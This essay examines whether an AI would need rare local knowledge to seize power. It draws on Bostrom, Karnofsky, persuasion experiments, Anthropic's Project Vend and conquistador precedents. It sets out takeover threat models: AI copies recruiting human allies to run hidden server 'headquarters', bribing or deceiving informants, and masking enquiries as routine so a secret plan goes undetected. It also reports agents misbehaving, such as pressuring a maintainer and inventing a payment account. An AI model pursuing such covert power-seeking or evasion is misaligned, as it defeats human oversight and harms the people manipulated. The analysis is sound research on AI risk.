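In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a system able to improve its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach", because it can develop any it lacks. He lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to a system seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's guide to the chapter for an online reading group, explains that a system that began with strong AI research skills might use them to build social skills.

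The list contains skills and no facts about particular people. A system might develop a new skill largely by working on itself, but it would need an outside source to learn that a farmer has a right to use a lane. Better skills would still help it find such facts, by making it better at searching, interviewing people or stealing information. Bostrom's claim therefore supports acquisition on demand only indirectly.

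In the opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, Bostrom gives information a larger role, crediting human success partly to people's ability to accumulate it over generations. One discussion question in *Superintelligence 8* is why general intelligence should get the credit, when the decisive change might have been a better ability to store and communicate information. AI systems are very good at storing and copying information, but if information is the source of power, the gaps in what they know also matter more.

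In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't need superhuman abilities to defeat humanity. He supposes that training the first AI system as capable as a person takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year each (10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, in total). He argues that these copies could work together to recruit human allies by persuasion, payment or threats. The allies could buy property and rent servers in their own names, giving the copies a hidden "headquarters" that people couldn't easily shut down.

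Karnofsky doesn't discuss rare or local knowledge, but by his numbers, a shortage of attention probably wouldn't keep AI from acquiring it. Three hundred million AI copies would be nearly 100,000 for each American county, more than enough to read every public record. They would help much less with unwritten facts. A county office might have only six employees who know how it really works, and they couldn't answer questions from anywhere near 100,000 copies.

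Copies of one model also begin with the same gaps. A million copies with identical weights know no more about a thousand towns than one copy does, whereas a million people from those towns would each know something about their own. Karnofsky compares his AI population to a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. The comparison supports the sceptic on this point, because those people would also know little about Pellow.

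However, Karnofsky expects people to put AI systems to work throughout the economy before any attempt to take control. A copy that had spent two years handling a town's permits and email would know a lot about how decisions there are made, and it would have learned this through ordinary work rather than in training or in response to a plan. If he is right about deployment, such work may be a more important source of local knowledge than search. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about privacy applies here, since a town could refuse to let the system keep what it learned or share it with copies elsewhere.

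### Obtaining local knowledge from those who have it

Powerful people and organisations also lack most of the local knowledge they depend on. A president can't name most of the country's county clerks. A supermarket chain that wants to build in Pellow hires a lawyer who has appeared before the local planning board for 20 years. The captain in Scott's example never learns the harbour, because a pilot who knows it comes aboard. According to this reply, an AI system with money or authority could also rely on people who have local knowledge, so it wouldn't need that knowledge in advance.

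This reply shows that actors can use local knowledge without having it themselves, but not that getting it is always easy. The captain's case is unusually favourable because captains know they need a pilot, the port checks that its pilots are competent, a pilot is ready when the ship arrives, and nobody involved has anything to hide.

An outsider may not know what to ask. Someone working for the builder in Pellow would ask how each board member is likely to vote, and might get five honest answers without anyone mentioning the engineer. It would help more to ask whose objection the board has never overruled, but that question occurs mainly to people who already suspect the answer. A good interviewer can partly overcome this by asking open questions, such as what usually goes wrong with applications like this one. A model that has read about planning disputes in thousands of other towns would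 also know that boards often defer to technical staff, so it could suggest asking about them even if it couldn't say who matters in Pellow.

Judging the informant is harder, because the people who know most often have a stake in the outcome. Suppose a yes-or-no question has no obvious answer in advance, and each of two informants is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently and agree, the chance that they are right rises to

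0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.

If both informants heard the story from the same cousin, the figure stays at 80%. To know which figure applies, the outsider has to know how the informants are connected, which is another local fact. A company can check its lawyer's record and dismiss her if her advice is bad, but an AI system that pays a stranger for information, especially in secret, has fewer ways to punish a lie.

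Some facts arrive too late to be useful. Davis remarks in his review that running a machine faster only saves time. It may not save much time when the work involves other people. Suppose a task takes ten days, six spent thinking and four waiting for people to reply. A system that thinks 1,000 times as fast still needs just over four days, so it finishes only about 2.5 times as fast. It can shorten the wait by asking different people many questions at once, but not when each answer determines the next question. A four-day wait matters little for a planning application that takes months, but it could be too long for a plan that depends on a judge's decision tonight.

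Questions can also reveal a plan. If each of 20 enquiries has a 3% chance of reaching someone who would interfere, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. This might matter to a system that has to stay hidden, though not to a builder who openly wants a permit. The system could limit the risk by making requests that attract no attention because people make them every day, such as a lawyer asking to see a deed. Karnofsky's hidden headquarters relies on the same kind of cover, since it could look like a group of people renting servers to run a finance business. A stranger who asks which deputy the sheriff trusts could not pass the question off as routine.

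Acquiring knowledge only when it is needed therefore works best for actors who operate openly, have time, and can reward honest advice. It looks least promising for a secret, urgent plan that depends on personal loyalties. This matters for claims about AI takeover because many takeover scenarios involve secrecy, at least at first.

### A plan that rests on 20 local facts

A small error rate can ruin a plan that depends on many facts. Suppose a plan works only if 20 local facts are all correct, and each has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, although on average only one is wrong. If the planner catches and corrects four in every five errors before acting, each fact is 99% likely to be correct, and the chance that all 20 are correct rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. To raise that chance to 95%, the planner would have to catch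 and correct about 19 in every 20 errors.

Requiring every fact to be right is only one way to make a plan:

| Plan, with each fact 95% likely to be right | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All 20 facts must be right | 36% |
| All 20 must be right, but the planner first corrects four in five errors | 82% |
| The plan survives up to two errors among the 20 | 92% |
| The plan needs only five facts | 77% |
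| Three separate attempts, each needing 20 different facts | 74% |

A planner who can survive two errors does better than one who corrects most errors but can't survive any that remain. Shorter plans also help. Repeated attempts help too if the first failure doesn't alert people. Someone refused a permit in Pellow loses some time and money but can apply in the next town, whereas someone who tries to bribe a clerk and fails may not get a second attempt anywhere.

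The assumption of independent errors matters too. If one informant supplied all 20 facts and was either entirely reliable or entirely wrong, the chance that all are right would be 95%. But in the other 5% of cases every fact would be wrong, and even a planner who could survive two errors would fail. Real errors are probably partly correlated, because people tend to be mistaken or dishonest about related things.

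How many errors a planner can catch depends on the kind of error. A wrong telephone number shows up as soon as someone calls it. The planner can check a hearing date against the town's notice and an owner's name against the land register. These checks take little effort and do no harm, and catching more than four in five such errors seems realistic for a careful system. Finder and colleagues' test with hard-to-read websites showed that current agents aren't always so careful.

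Mistakes about loyalty and intention are much harder to catch. A planner may believe that the engineer follows the retired board member's opinion, and every available document may fit that belief. The only real test might be to propose something the two men disagree about and see what happens, but by then the plan has begun. If half of the 20 facts were of this sort and the planner caught none of the errors in them, the chance of success would be 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or 54%, even if the planner corrected four in five of the other errors.

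Checking a list also can't reveal what the list leaves out. If there is a one-in-five chance that it omits a decisive fact, the 82% falls to about 65%.

Much of this arithmetic does not apply to plans that avoid local detail. Several of Bostrom's superpowers, including hacking and technological research, could work the same way in many places, because widely used software has the same flaws wherever it runs. Karnofsky imagines AI systems developing weapons that could overpower armies. Systems with such weapons would not need to know a planning board's opinions. But the planners of a weapons factory or headquarters would still need local facts about the site, such as its landlord, power supply and neighbours, though they could choose a place where those facts were easy to get.

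### What each side would expect to see

Closed-book scores can't settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that models lack rare facts. A more useful comparison would give the same local task to two copies of one system. One copy would first spend months with a town's records and employees, while the other would start with only a budget, a search tool and a telephone. If power requires rare knowledge in advance, the prepared copy should keep a large lead even when the other has plenty of time and money, and stronger models shouldn't narrow it much. If learning it as needed is enough, the lead should shrink as the budget grows and the models improve, and persist mainly in urgent or secret tasks.

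One way to test Narayanan and Kapoor's account is to measure how quickly a system learns one organisation after another. A system that has learned the work of ten county offices should need nearly as long to learn the eleventh if each depends on its own tacit knowledge, but far less time if most of what it learned applies elsewhere. Their two explicit predictions are also testable. A system that regularly beat trained teams at forecasting elections by a clear margin would count against them, and so would one that could persuade people to do things that seriously harmed their own interests. Persuading people to make small charitable donations wouldn't be enough because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people often give to charity voluntarily.

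Davis's doubts would gain support if AI systems kept improving at reasoning but the people and companies using them gained little extra influence over events. Researchers could attribute this to missing local knowledge only if the users' influence rose when the same systems got access to private records or well-placed informants.

Bostrom's view implies that a system strong in a few general skills should soon become good at others, including finding people who know what it doesn't. Karnofsky's implies that the number of AI systems and the resources they control should matter more than what any one of them knows at the start. If either view is right, capable agents that lack some knowledge should hire, persuade or deceive someone who has it, and do so more reliably as they improve. If agents with money and telephones instead kept producing confident plans based on the official list of duties,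 that would support the sceptic's view.

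## Evidence on acting with and without particular knowledge

The sceptic claims that a system needs facts about particular people before it can act effectively. If so, a model should be more persuasive when it has facts about the person it is addressing. Researchers have tested this by giving a model personal details about some listeners but not others.

### Persuasion with and without personal details

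Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated in writing for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received information about the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

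The researchers ran 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information. Compared with human opponents who had no details, GPT-4 with details raised the odds that participants would move towards their opponent's view by 81.2%. GPT-4 without details raised them by 21.9%, and humans with details lowered them by 15.7%, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal details to a human without them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the details. This is easy to miss. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, gives the figure as the gain over a persuader without such data, but doesn't mention that this persuader was human. Salvi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with and without the details. They first reported a significant difference, but their *Author Correction* (2026) says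 this was a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the details, but the 95% interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

Larger experiments found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, recruited 8,587 people in the United States and had GPT-4 write most of them a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Tailored messages raised support for the issue by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Tailoring to nine details about the reader worked no better than tailoring to one.

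*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, using three methods of personalization. The simplest gave the model the listener's initial opinion and written reasons for it. The other two trained models on this information together with nine demographic and political details. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, telling the models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive.

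| Study | Format | Effect of personal details | 95% interval or significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Ten-minute debate | +48.7% in odds | −2.9% to +127.6% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One message | −1.37 points | Not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversation | +0.43 points | 0.22 to 0.64 |

After the correction, these results no longer clearly conflict, because the debate study was too small to rule out a benefit as small as the one in the 2025 experiments. If the debates did produce a larger benefit, the format might explain it, though nobody has tested this. GPT-4 had to keep each contribution to one or two sentences, so choosing an argument that suited the listener may have mattered more than it does in a long conversation full of facts.

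The type of information may also matter. Critics of the 2024 experiment argued that psychological characteristics would work better than simple demographic details. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that tailoring may need richer data, but noted that political campaigns usually have simple demographic data. The 2025 experiments partly address the criticism because they gave the models people's own reasons for their views. But none of these experiments gave a model facts about the listener's debts, friendships or role in a decision, such as the Pellow engineer's trust in a retired board member.

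Tailoring a message to wrong details can make it less persuasive than leaving it untailored. Hackenburg and Margetts also tailored some messages to false details, and these raised support by 3.12 points, about half as much as untailored messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that falsely personalised donation appeals consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals did better in only one of two studies.

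As a rough illustration, suppose correct details add 0.43 points and wrong ones subtract 3.08, the difference between the untailored and falsely tailored messages. Using the details would then help only if they were right more than 88% of the time. The two figures come from different formats, so the exact threshold means little. But a model that relies on inferred details, such as those models guess from Reddit comments, could easily do worse than one that ignores them.

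### How AI beat expert persuaders it did not know

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade strangers is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities. It covered 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy issues, AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a test with real money, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

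The persuaders and listeners were strangers. For the policy issues, the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, and their main account of the experiments doesn't mention giving it personal details. The AI could still learn from what listeners wrote during the conversation, which typically lasted six exchanges. The result suggests that, at least on national issues, a persuader can succeed without knowing anything particular about the listener beforehand.

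The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and reply length to human levels, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

This makes it uncertain whether the advantage would carry over to a small local dispute. Models are trained on a great deal of text about national policy, but one arguing before Pellow's planning board would have far fewer facts about the old feed mill and its drainage. It could invent some, and listeners in the study mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. A board member who has watched the site flood would be harder to fool. In the study, the AI's lead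 over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue.

Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the listener knows and trusts. Among people they surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline would matter little for a vote next week, but more for a plan that needs someone's support for years.

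Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated.

These experiments also didn't test choosing whom to persuade, because the researchers supplied the listener. A builder's agent in Pellow would have to discover that the engineer matters more than the board's chair. Even the right person may refuse. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed a real software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer had rejected it.

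### An AI shopkeeper in an office

Running a business requires local knowledge as well as persuasion. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. It could search the web and keep notes, but it lost money.

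A second phase used newer models and better tools. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of that phase, describes further mistakes. The table separates missing facts from poor judgement in some errors from both phases.

| Phase | What Claudius did | Missing fact or poor judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that offered it free | Judgement, since it kept the price after a customer told it |
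| 1 | Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | Both: it lacked the price but quoted one without checking |
| 1 | Passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 online | Judgement |
| 1 | Told customers to send money to an account it had made up | Both: it lacked the right account and invented one |
| 2 | Was ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law bans | Apparently a missing fact, since the agents cancelled the plan once told |
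| 2 | Accepted a false claim about how a group of staff had voted | Both: it lacked the true result and didn't ask for evidence |

Few of these errors came only from missing local facts. In the Coke Zero case, Claudius learned the decisive fact but didn't act on it. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then began offering them again within days. Knowing such facts in advance might not have helped, since Claudius didn't consistently use them when it had them.

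The onion contract is closer to what defenders of acquiring knowledge on demand would expect. The law is obscure, but one remark from an employee was enough to stop the deal. Claudius was lucky that someone who knew the law read the conversation. The agents researched suppliers and prices but saw no legal problem, which shows how hard it is to know what to ask.

The vote was the error most like the problem in Pellow, because it depended on an informant who might be lying. An employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the organisation had chosen a certain name for the shop's new AI manager. Claudius then confused choosing a name with choosing a manager and announced that a staff member called Mihir was now chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to intervene.

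In the second phase, Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had a record of customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, although they often led to higher prices and longer waits.

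The later version had facts that the earlier one lacked, mainly because people had built records for it and made it consult them. Anthropic didn't train a model specially to run the shop. Anthropic also changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, and the staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the improvement can't be attributed to better information alone.

Adding a second agent, a manager called Seymour Cash, didn't supply the missing judgement. Cash cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. One would expect the same weakness in a large population of copies.

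Project Vend shows that an agent can run a simple local business with little prior knowledge of it if people supply records and correct its mistakes. The agent, Claudius, had an unusual amount of help, since it could message its customers at any time and Andon Labs restocked the shelves. But many customers also enjoyed tricking it, which made the setting unusually hostile. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes, but a snack shop would still be weak evidence about agents that have to act secretly or against people's interests.

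### Conquerors who found local allies

People have sometimes gained power in places they barely knew. In *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo discusses Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque in the ports of the Indian Ocean. He uses these cases to argue that a group can take over without starting with more power than everyone else combined. He attributes the victories mainly to technology and strategy, but they also show how outsiders can acquire local knowledge.

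When Cortés attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. They knew the roads, the cities and the grievances of neighbouring peoples, while Cortés had arrived on the coast only two years earlier.

He depended on interpreters to deal with them. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a defeated Maya town had given to the Spaniards, spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck, translated her Maya into Spanish until she learned Spanish. An earlier interpreter, a Maya man named Melchor whom Spaniards had captured in 1517, escaped and urged a local town to fight the Spaniards.

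The other two conquerors also had local help. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a war between two brothers for the throne. He used interpreters he had taken on an earlier voyage. Timoji, a local privateer, encouraged Albuquerque to attack Goa in 1510 and supplied ships and men. Before Albuquerque captured Malacca a year later, Portuguese prisoners there sent him information about the city.

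In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that popular accounts give a handful of Spaniards too much credit. He emphasises epidemic disease, divisions among native peoples, and the many native and African fighters on the Spanish side. In his view, the Tlaxcalans and others were pursuing their own aims, so treating them as instruments of Cortés is misleading. They knew the region far better than he did but misjudged what he would do after victory, when the Spanish broke their treaties and took control.

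Readers of Kokotajlo's essay also pointed out that smallpox killed many Aztecs and disrupted their army's chain of command before the final assault, so the victory may be weak evidence of what a small group can do against a healthy society. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Europeans in Africa or Asia, and that it was probably a contributing factor rather than the main cause. An objector answered that Albuquerque had mostly captured trading ports, which is less remarkable than conquering a civilisation. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had since read more history and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

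The cases support the idea that outsiders can get local knowledge from people who have it, even when their aims are very ambitious. They are weaker evidence that outsiders can do this quickly and in secret. All three men arrived openly with armed followers. Two Spanish expeditions had explored the Mexican coast before Cortés, and Pizarro had already made two unsuccessful voyages towards Peru.

### An expedition without an interpreter

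Pánfilo de Narváez led an expedition to Florida in 1528. One of his officers, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, wrote in an account published in 1542 that he had advised Narváez not to leave the ships, because the pilots disagreed about where they were, the Spaniards had no interpreter, and they knew nothing about the land or its people.

Narváez went inland anyway with about 300 men. They were looking for Apalachee, where they understood from local people's signs that they would find gold. They found maize but no gold, came under attack and lost contact with their ships. They built boats to escape along the coast, and nearly all of them drowned, starved or died of disease. Only four of them reached other Spaniards in Mexico, in 1536. By then the four had spent years among native peoples, learned several languages and worked as healers.

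Ignorance was only one cause of the expedition's failure. Narváez had also lost ships and men before he reached Florida, and a better leader might have turned back. But the failure shows that local people can't easily pass on what they know to someone who doesn't understand them. The survivors eventually learned what the local people knew, but far too late to save the expedition.

### The missing record of failures

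Famous conquests are a poor guide to an outsider's chances because failed expeditions leave less of a record. If 30 expeditions each had a one-in-ten chance of success, about three would succeed, and someone who read only about those three would not learn that most attempts failed. People know the details of the Florida disaster largely because four men survived to describe it.

Kokotajlo's three cases can show that outsiders could succeed, but not how likely they were to do so. Adding a few failures wouldn't be enough to estimate how much local knowledge helped, because some expeditions with good interpreters and allies must also have failed, and others may have succeeded despite knowing very little. Historians would need a list of expeditions chosen without regard to their outcomes, with a record of what each leader knew at the start, what local help the leader obtained, and how large and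 well armed the force was.

### What nobody has tested

Researchers could compare prepared and unprepared agents on a harmless local decision, such as a library's opening hours. In each group, half of the agents would choose whom to approach, and the researchers would choose for the rest. If the persuasion results for national issues carry over, preparation should make little difference when the researchers choose the listener, but it might matter much more when the agent has to work out whose opinion affects the decision.

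No published study appears to have compared agents acting with and without knowledge of a particular place. The persuasion experiments varied personal details but not knowledge of a place, and Project Vend had no comparison shop run by an agent that knew the office well from the start. These studies also do not show whether an agent can discover an unwritten loyalty before making a decision that depends on it.
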